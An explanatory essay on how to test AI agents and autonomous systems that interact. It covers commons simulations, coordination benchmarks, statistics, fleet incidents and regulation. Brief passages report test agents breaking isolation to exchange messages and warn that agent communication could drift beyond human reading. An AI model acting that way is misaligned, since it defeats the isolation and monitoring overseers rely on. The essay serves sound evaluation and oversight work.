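GovSim tests whether agents can preserve a shared resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents fish a simulated lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see and discuss one another's catches, and the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends permanently.

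The five agents can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. If each takes 12, the stock at the start of the month falls from 100 tons to 80 to 40, and they empty the lake in the third month. But the lake can sustain one agent taking 12 tons if the other four take 8 each, so a tester cannot judge one agent's catch without knowing the others'.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this problem and on two equivalent ones about grazing and pollution. The most successful, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for 12 months in 8 of 15 runs, while several smaller models exhausted it in the first month. The researchers then added a newcomer with instructions to pursue only its own profit, and the group succeeded in 5 of 15 runs. That drop could easily be chance. A score for how equally the agents shared the resource also fell, from 94 to 72 out of 100, which is stronger evidence that the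 newcomer changed the group's behaviour.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) notes that all five agents in GovSim run on the same model. GovSim therefore tests a model in self-play, except that the newcomer has different instructions. A model that preserves the lake with copies of itself could still overfish it with partners that divide the catch differently.

Rehm's experiments used a version of the game with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, though not the strongest available in September 2026. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round and starves if it can't cover a shortfall from its savings. The agents may also write laws as short programs, which take effect if a majority votes for them. With plenty of fish, groups without laws completed all 12 rounds with nobody starving in 21 of 40 runs, compared with 30 for groups with laws.

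This difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035), but it was one of six comparisons, and p rises to 0.211 after correcting for that. The experiment suggests, but does not establish, that making laws helps. The success rate without laws, 52.5%, is almost the same as GPT-4o's 53.3% in 2024, but the two are not comparable because the rules and the definition of success differ.

### Changing one feature of the team

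To find out how much a team's organisation matters, testers can keep the models and the task the same and change only the organisation. Rehm did this with a lake too small to feed all five agents by fishing alone:

| Arrangement | Runs in which nobody starved, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| No laws | 0 |
| Laws passed by majority vote | 1 |
| Laws decided by one agent | 6 |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 11 |
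| Majority vote, with a shared reserve of 100 units | 11 |

The agents could have reduced the demand for fish by removing a member, and they often proposed this. Under majority vote, only 3.4% of these proposals passed. When one agent decided alone, all of them passed, but most groups still failed. The number of successful runs rose only from 1 to 6, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.062).

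The last two arrangements have the same score, but the agents removed at least one member in all 11 successful runs with extended reasoning, whereas all five members survived in 10 of the 11 successful runs with a reserve. An oracle that counted only runs without starvation would rate the two arrangements equally, so the tester also needs to record how many members remain.

A fair comparison of team structures also has to account for how much computation each one uses. Suppose three agents that check one another's work succeed on 70% of tasks and a single agent succeeds on 62%. If the team makes three times as many calls to the model, the gain may come from the extra attempts. Letting the single agent try three times and choose its best answer would give a fairer baseline.

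### Planting an error at a handover

A complete run can show that the final answer was wrong, but it may not show how well the agents correct one another. To measure that, testers can introduce an error themselves. The same technique produced labelled failures for testing automatic diagnosis, but here the aim is to measure how far an error travels:

1. Record a successful run and choose a message that passes from one agent to the next.
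2. Change one fact in the message, for instance a delivery date from the 14th to the 24th, and keep the style natural.
3. Continue the run from there many times, and record at each later agent whether the error has been repeated, questioned or corrected.
4. Continue the unchanged run the same number of times, to find out how often the agents fail without the planted error.
5. Repeat with other messages, other kinds of error and other team structures.

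Suppose each agent that receives the false date corrects it 30% of the time. If their chances are independent, the error survives four agents with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. Agents built on the same model may instead all miss the same errors. Imagine that half of the planted errors are obvious, so that each agent corrects them 60% of the time, and that no agent ever notices the other half. The first agent still corrects 30% overall, but the proportion that survives all four is

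0.5 × 0.4⁴ + 0.5 ≈ 51%.

Measuring the correction rate at each handover would distinguish the two cases. If the agents' chances of correcting an error were independent, each agent would correct about 30% of the errors that reach it. In the second case, the rate falls from 30% at the first agent to 17% at the second and 8% at the third, because earlier agents have already corrected the obvious errors. Adding a fifth checker of the same kind would hardly help, but a different model, or a program that compares the date with the original order, might help more.

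The results apply to the kinds of error the tester planted. A false date is easy to track, but an unjustified change of emphasis, such as dropping the word "possibly", can matter just as much and takes more judgement to score.

### How many runs does a 5-point difference need?

Designers often claim that a new way of coordinating agents raises the success rate by a few percentage points. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) examined how large such a difference can be when the coordination method has no effect.

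They used 100 customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ²-bench, with Claude Haiku 4.5 playing both the assistant and the customer. They compared three designs. One shared no information between attempts, another gave the assistant a summary of earlier failures, and the third warned it when it repeated an action from a failed attempt. On the first attempt there were no earlier failures to report, so all three should have performed equally well. They then repeated the experiment with the same tasks:

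| First attempts only | Original experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing compared with warnings | 10 points better | No difference |
| Summaries compared with warnings | 18 points better | 3 points worse |

The 18-point difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.012). A team that stopped there could have reported a large benefit from the summaries, even though they did not exist yet.

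Kaliyev and Maryanskyy therefore recommend a separate score for trials in which the coordination method could have affected the outcome. In their study, these were second attempts at tasks that had failed the first time. Neither form of sharing showed a benefit in these trials, but only 8 to 17 tasks in each comparison had different outcomes under the two designs, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

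Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also list ten published results from eight papers on coordination. Seven report gains of less than 12 points, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference between no sharing and warnings. The papers used different models, tasks and measures, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy present the list as an illustration, so it is not evidence that seven of ten coordination designs have no real effect. In a smaller experiment with airline tasks, the differences between their own three designs on first attempts were about zero.

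The 12-point limit also depends on the number of tasks. It comes from 200 pairs of attempts, and the designs had different outcomes in 29% of them. This gives a margin of error of about ±7 points around an average difference of 5 points. With 2,000 pairs, the margin would be about ±2.4 points. A published gain of 6 points could therefore be convincing if it came from enough tasks. Even a 13-point gain could be luck if it came from very few.

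The number of tasks needed for each design is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For success rates of 50% and 55%, the formula gives

7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560.

Trying both designs on the same tasks reduces the number, because differences in difficulty affect both equally. If the designs have different outcomes on a proportion d of tasks, the requirement is about 7.85d/(p₁ − p₂)². Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculated the following numbers with slightly more exact formulas and d = 0.32:

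| Improvement from a success rate of 50% | Separate tasks for each design | Same tasks for both designs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,565 | 1,003 |
| 10 points | 388 | 249 |
| 15 points | 170 | 110 |
| 20 points | 93 | 61 |

The benchmark has only 114 public tasks of this kind. Running each design nine times on all of them would give 1,026 pairs, but these would mainly show which design is better on those 114 tasks. The team would need new tasks to show that the improvement generalizes.

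Repeated runs can also understate the variation if they all come from one session. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) compared pairs of sessions in which teams of coding agents had the same configuration and model identifier. In one pair, the agents averaged 31.4 messages per run in one session and 2.0 in the other. Paired sessions gave similar results when the task forced the agents to work in a chain, and differed most when the agents could organise the work themselves. A developer who ran the old design on Monday and the new one on Tuesday might mistake such a difference for an improvement. It is safer to test both designs in each of several sessions.

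### Are the trials independent?

The sample sizes above assume that one trial does not affect another. Testers must check this assumption, because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated test agents had exchanged messages. Trials can also affect each other without messages, for instance if an agent saves a file that a later agent reads, or if all the agents use the same overloaded service.

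If trials run in batches of m, and the results within a batch have correlation ρ, then n trials provide about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 1,000 trials in batches of 20 and a correlation of only 0.1, this is 1,000/2.9, or about 345. If the correlation is 1, there are effectively 50 trials, one for each batch.

Testers can look for contact between trials by giving each trial a different made-up word, such as a fictional customer's name, and searching the records of all the other trials for it. If the word turns up, information has passed between trials. Its absence is weaker evidence that the trials were isolated, because an agent could pass on something useful without the name, so testers should also check whether results within a batch resemble one another more than they resemble results from other batches.

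### Evidence for agents that meet other organisations' agents

Simulations let testers run many trials safely, but real users and partners will behave in ways that the simulations leave out. In its 2025 report on risk analysis for groups of language-model agents, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, proposed making tests more realistic in stages, with the potential for harm increasing only gradually. At each stage, testers combine evidence from simulation, observation, benchmarks and red teaming, in which they deliberately try to make the system fail.

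For the shop's purchasing agent, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent deals with | What could stop the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Artificial suppliers and money | It accepts bad early offers |
| Closed trial | A real supplier's agent, with no real orders | The agents misunderstand each other's quantities |
| Pilot | Small real orders that an employee approves | The employee often has to correct them |
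| Limited service | Real orders up to a spending limit | Complaints or unexplained purchases |

A good result at one stage justifies taking the risk of the next stage, but the next stage is still needed. An agent may pass the simulation because the simulated suppliers always answer politely and on time. The pilot can also hide problems. If the employee corrects the 5% of orders that the agent gets wrong, the right goods will still arrive, so testers have to record the orders before the employee corrects them.

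The 2025 report concerned agents under one organisation's control. Its successor, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, covers agents that interact across organisational boundaries. It distinguishes three tiers according to how much common governance the agents are sure to have:

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Consequence for a tester |
|---|---|---|
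| Singular | One organisation governs all of them | It can run, change and inspect every agent |
| Federated | Several organisations accept shared rules | It needs the others' cooperation for joint tests and records |
| Open | No central authority exists | It may not know who the partners are |

The last column shows what the tiers imply for testing. Reid and colleagues focus mainly on risks, controls and who can apply them. They argue that each tier adds new kinds of failure and moves more of the controls beyond any one organisation's reach. In the singular tier, a company that finds two of its agents misunderstanding each other can rewrite both. In the federated tier, it can rewrite only its own agent and may need the other members to agree on a common message format. In the open tier, failures can involve whole populations of agents, and preventing them may depend on public infrastructure,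 such as a reliable way to identify agents.

The framework synthesizes existing research, and Reid and colleagues describe their selection of failures as incomplete. It is useful for planning tests because it keeps a company from treating evidence from one tier as evidence about another. For example, ten thousand successful orders between a company's own departments would not show how its agent responds when a supplier's agent conceals a fee.

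Reid and colleagues also warn that communication between agents could drift into forms people cannot follow. That would weaken any oracle that relies on reading the messages. Members of a federated system could require agents to state important commitments in fixed fields, whatever else the agents write to each other.

One option in open environments, which are among the settings Reid and colleagues consider, is to restrict what the agent may do. The shop could let its agent buy only from registered suppliers, pay no more than €500 per order and accept only offers with a product code, quantity, price and date. A separate program could enforce these limits regardless of the messages the agent received, and testers could check that program exhaustively at the boundaries, for example with orders of €500.00 and €500.01. The agent could still choose a poor supplier or order the wrong shirts, but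 each such order would cost at most €500. The shop would also have to limit the number of orders to keep the agent from repeating the mistake all night.

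## How long does a test result hold, and what do authorities require?

The shop's €500 limit works however much its suppliers' agents change, because a separate program enforces it. Most results about interacting systems are less durable. If a tester finds that a driverless car merges safely among six other makes, the result applies to the versions on the road that month. Even if the car itself doesn't change, the result can expire because the other cars receive updates, one kind becomes more common, or there are more of them.

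### How quickly a result expires

Suppose each of six partner systems is updated every eight weeks, on unrelated dates. That makes 6/8 = 0.75 updates a week, so about three arrive during a four-week test campaign. The chance that all six systems stay the same throughout is (1/2)⁶, or one in 64. If the testers then take four weeks to write their report, every partner will have changed since the first day of testing by the time they finish.

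Test results for groups of systems go out of date faster than results for pairs. If three of a system's six partners have been updated, its pair results with the other three are still current. But the six partners can form 20 different groups of three, and only one of those groups contains no updated partner.

Scheduling helps a little. If the tester runs one session with each partner at a random time in the campaign, each result has a one-in-four chance of being out of date by the last day. A tester who knows the release dates can hold each session just after an update instead of just before it.

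A test result may still hold after a partner is updated, since the update might only correct a map. Suppose 5% of updates change a partner's behaviour enough to alter the result. The six partners produce 39 updates a year, so the chance that the result still holds is about 50% after 18 weeks and 14% (0.95³⁹) after a year. The 5% is invented, but a tester could estimate the real figure by rerunning a fixed set of encounters after each update.

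A change in the mix of partners is easier to handle. If difficult partners become more common, a system's overall failure rate rises even though no software has changed. Testers can recalculate the overall rate without running more tests, but only if they recorded a separate rate for each kind of partner.

As a fleet grows, its cars can have encounters that no earlier test included. Suppose a company has an average of 0.1 cars at a busy junction at any moment, and the cars arrive independently. Five or more will be there together for about one minute in 25 years. If the fleet grows tenfold, the average becomes one car, and five or more will be there together for about five minutes a day. Real cars also gather at places such as depots and concerts, so these encounters may happen sooner than the calculation suggests.

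### What larger fleets revealed

On the night of 28 June 2022, a group of driverless cars from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, stopped near the junction of Gough and Fulton Streets in San Francisco and blocked traffic for a couple of hours. Cruise apologised for an issue that had made some of its cars "cluster together", but did not say what caused it. The following month, Wired reported that, according to internal messages, nearly 60 cars across the city had lost contact with a company server and stopped over a 90-minute period.

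Asking whether a single car would have failed in the same conditions helps distinguish a common cause from an interaction. By Wired's account, a lone Cruise car that lost contact with the server would also have stopped, so the stoppage had a common cause. The number of cars mainly affected the consequences, since several stopped together can close a street rather than cause the nuisance that one would.

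In the summer of 2024, neighbours of a car park that Waymo had begun to use in San Francisco complained that its empty cars were honking at one another, sometimes at four in the morning. Waymo explained that it had recently added a feature that honked when another car reversed too close, to avoid low-speed collisions. The feature had worked well in city traffic, but the company had not anticipated how often its own cars would set it off while parking, so it changed the software.

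A single Waymo car would have parked without honking. Simulating two copies in a car park could have exposed the problem beforehand, but only with an oracle that counted honks, because an oracle for collisions would have scored each honk as a success.

The third case combines the two. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars stalled at junctions and added to the jams. The company explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

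The power cut triggered requests from many cars, but one car by itself would have received its answer quickly. The cars might have been miles apart, but they delayed one another by competing for the same staff, which is dependence through a shared resource. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 5. If a power cut raises this to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front, a queue that a pilot fleet of 50 cars could not have produced.

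Waymo wrote that it adopted the confirmation rule out of caution when its service was small, and that the rule had been adequate in smaller power cuts. Its fix was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The December account omits the waiting times, so outsiders cannot use it to check how much of the congestion the backlog caused.

In all three cases the cars belonged to one company, which could change all of them. If the honking had started between two companies' cars, each company could reasonably have argued that the other should change its software.

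### Retesting when a partner changes

An agent may need to be tested again after a partner's update. According to *Transforming the Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2024 paper from the American National Security Agency, cooperating agents will probably receive updates on different schedules. For example, some may adopt encryption before others, which can disturb the timing of the data they share. Testing each agent after its own update might not reveal this problem, because the delay matters only to agents that combine the data.

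Repeating the whole campaign after every update is impractical, because with 39 updates a year, four-week campaigns would take 156 weeks. It could also make the group less safe if a company delayed a security fix to avoid triggering tests for everyone else. A tester can instead run a short screening test after each update and repeat the full campaign only if that test finds a change.

The screening test should measure the smallest gap between the cars in each run, as well as counting failures. The tester needs about 2,300 runs with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. If the smallest gap varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 metres, detecting a 1-metre change in its average takes only about 140 runs with each version. A smaller average gap is a good reason to look further, although it does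 not prove that failures are more common.

A partner that learns in service may change without a software release to trigger a new test. Haugh and colleagues concluded in 2018 that such systems need periodic regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check for lost performance. They also saw a need for models that predict how learning will affect a system or its team, because a periodic test measures the system only on the day of the test.

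Haugh and colleagues warn that any change to software developed with formal methods may also invalidate its proofs unless engineers apply the methods again. An assume-guarantee proof limits this work because, when a partner system changes, engineers need to recheck only whether the new version still has the property that the proof assumes. If it does, the conclusion about the pair still holds.

### Fielding in stages

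Operators can limit the damage from an unexpected interaction by adding systems gradually and tracking how incidents increase. If a fleet doubles in the same area and its cars move independently, encounters between two of its own cars should roughly quadruple. An operator that recorded 5 minor incidents between its own cars last month should expect about 20 a month after doubling the fleet. If it records 60, something besides the number of encounters is probably causing the extra incidents, and the operator should find out what before adding more cars.

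A gradual software release can reveal little about how updated systems interact with each other. Suppose a company updates 5% of its cars, chosen at random, and watches for problems before updating the rest. If its cars meet at random, 9.5% of the encounters between them pair a new version with an old one, but only 0.25% pair two new ones. A fault like the honking, which needs two cars with the same new feature, would rarely appear until the company updated the rest. The company could instead start by updating all the cars in one district, where they would mostly meet each other.

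The usefulness of staged fielding also depends on what happens during each stage. A fleet can grow for a year without a large power cut, so the operator has to create some of the load itself. It could have every car send a dummy request for confirmation in the same minute and measure how long the answers take. This takes little effort and tests the queue at the current size of the fleet.

### Monitors that watch the partners

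Between tests, software can check whether partners still behave as assumed in the tests. Suppose a car was tested for merging on the assumption that 10% of other drivers refuse to make room. A monitor can count the refusals in each batch of 100 merges and raise an alarm if there are 19 or more. If the true rate is still 10%, it raises a false alarm in about one batch in 200. If an update to a popular car raises the rate to 25%, the monitor raises an alarm in more than nine batches out of ten.

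A car that merges 20 times a day takes five days to complete a batch, while a fleet of 1,000 such cars completes one about every seven minutes. Pooling the fleet's data makes detection much faster, but it would also produce about one false alarm a day, so the operator would want larger batches or a higher threshold.

The monitor must also trigger a suitable response. Telling every car to stop could block the streets, as in San Francisco, but telling them to leave longer gaps would give the operator time to investigate.

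The National Security Agency paper proposes monitoring the whole group while it works. Each agent would record its messages, position and internal state in a distributed ledger, a shared record that the agents keep consistent without a central authority. The ledger would also establish the order of events, so an analyst could see whether an updated agent had started sending its data too late. The paper acknowledges that the organisations may have different standards and permissions for data access. Competing companies might be unwilling to share so much data, whereas a monitor that counts refusals needs only what a car can already observe.

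### Who has to test, and with which partners?

Aviation and drone services have common rules for how systems interact, and tests that check those rules. In contrast, rules for weapons, road vehicles and trading software mostly place duties on the owner or maker of a single system.

American policy on autonomous weapons dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense's revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires verification, validation and realistic testing of weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and of some less autonomous ones. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding advice on how to test.

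A United Nations forum adopted a regulation on automated driving for road vehicles on 24 June 2026. Its two main parts are a safety management system and a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The vehicles it covers include cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

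Algorithms that trade shares and other assets automatically depend on one another because each one's orders move the prices to which the others respond. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, sets out how investment firms must test such algorithms.

| Rule | Who tests | What the system meets in tests | When to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense directive | The military service or agency responsible for the weapon | Realistic conditions and adaptive adversaries | After changes to the weapon, or to its surroundings if they matter enough |
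| Department of Defense guidebook | Government test teams | Depends on the intended use, with attention to emergent behaviour | Throughout development and service |
| UN driving regulation | The manufacturer | Simulated, track and road traffic | As monitoring and safety management require |
| EU trading regulation | The investment firm | The exchange's systems and stressed market conditions | Before a substantial update, after a substantial change of access to the exchange, and in part every year |

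The directive requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", but it does not require them to test a weapon alongside other autonomous systems. An adaptive adversary might use such systems, so a realistic test could include some on the opposing side. The directive contains no equally specific provision for friendly ones. It also excludes unarmed vehicles. If an unarmed reconnaissance drone sends target positions to an armed one, the directive applies only to the armed drone, although an error in either could lead the armed drone to the wrong target.

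The Pentagon is also changing who does the testing. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a memorandum of 30 September 2026 that prepares for a separate command for autonomous warfare. Under the memorandum, a new office would take on developmental testing and a joint task force would handle operational testing. Centralizing this work could make it easier to test different services' systems together, but it does not ensure that such tests will happen.

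The UN framework leaves more to the manufacturer. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs's *ADS* (2026), a companion global regulation requires virtual, track and real-world tests, plus monitoring and reports after deployment. The summary includes no requirement about which other drivers or automated systems the car must be tested with. A manufacturer could fill its simulator with human drivers, copies of its own car or models of a competitor's, and each choice would support a different claim. Because the manufacturer has to present a safety case, an approval authority can at least ask which assumptions about other driverless cars the case relies on.

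The trading regulation is the most explicit about joint behaviour. A firm must ensure that its algorithm does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. Before using the algorithm, the firm must also check that it works correctly with the exchange's systems, much as drone suppliers check that they share plans correctly. The regulation does not require firms to test against competitors' algorithms, which are closely guarded. A firm has to model the other traders or replay old market data, but the traders in replayed data do not react to its orders.

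### When must testing be repeated?

Under the directive, the responsible service must test whether changes made after a weapon's first operational tests have weakened critical safety features. If a change gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a new search mode, the Pentagon's head of operational testing can order further tests of that state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

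The service must also monitor for changes in the "operational environment" that call for more testing. A new version of a friendly drone could reasonably count as such a change, but the directive does not define the phrase, so two services could treat the same update differently. The directive is clearer about enemies. A modified weapon may need a new senior review if it will face countermeasures substantially different from those considered in its original approval.

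The guidebook recognises that test results can expire. It lists the rapid pace of configuration changes among the reasons testers cannot easily generalise from particular results, and it supports continuous validation of systems that learn or change in service. This is good advice, but it is not mandatory.

A trading firm must test again when it substantially changes its own algorithm or its access to the exchange. A competitor's update does not trigger anything. If six competitors each updated their algorithms every eight weeks, 39 updates would pass between one of the firm's yearly self-assessments and the next, so the regulation relies on other protections in the meantime:

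- The firm must limit a new algorithm at first, for example in the number and value of its orders and the number of exchanges it uses.
- It must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.
- It must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders in an emergency.

The yearly assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest number of messages the firm's systems handled in the previous six months. The same rule would suit the remote staff of a driverless fleet, though it might have been too lenient for the power cut, because a citywide failure can multiply requests by much more than two.

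S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the UN framework covers a driving system's whole life, including monitoring after deployment. Monitoring can reveal that an unchanged car has begun to perform badly because other cars have changed. It is less useful for preventing the first incident, since the manufacturer learns of the change from its effects.

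### The rules at the end of 2026

The UN regulation is not yet in force, despite the forum's vote in June. The notice that began the formal procedure went out on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, by the end of January 2027. Even if it is adopted, a country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation from the start, is not bound by it on that date.

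In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the 2023 American directive and required annual reviews after that. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), published in October, still treated the directive as American policy and did not mention an update, but this is only weak evidence that the 2023 text remained in force. The memorandum also called for standard testing methods for national-security AI within 120 days and listed interoperability among the qualities that testing should assure. Those methods could include trials of several systems together, but the memorandum does not require such trials.

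Another American policy makes it easier to reuse old results. A memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September aims to speed up the approval of equipment for stopping hostile drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Approvers must also use test results that another service or agency has already accepted. Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had since issued a corrected copy.

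There is a good argument for this policy, since bases may face attack while officials repeat tests that somebody else has done properly. The policy is harder to apply when a result depends on which other autonomous systems are nearby. Suppose a drone interceptor passed its tests at a base where it was the only autonomous system, and a second base wants to use it beside another company's interceptor. The equipment and its purpose are the same, but the two machines might chase the same target and let another through, or mistake each other for intruders. An approver could treat the other company's interceptor as a material change and ask for a short joint trial. To notice the change, the approver needs a test report that lists the other systems present and their software versions.
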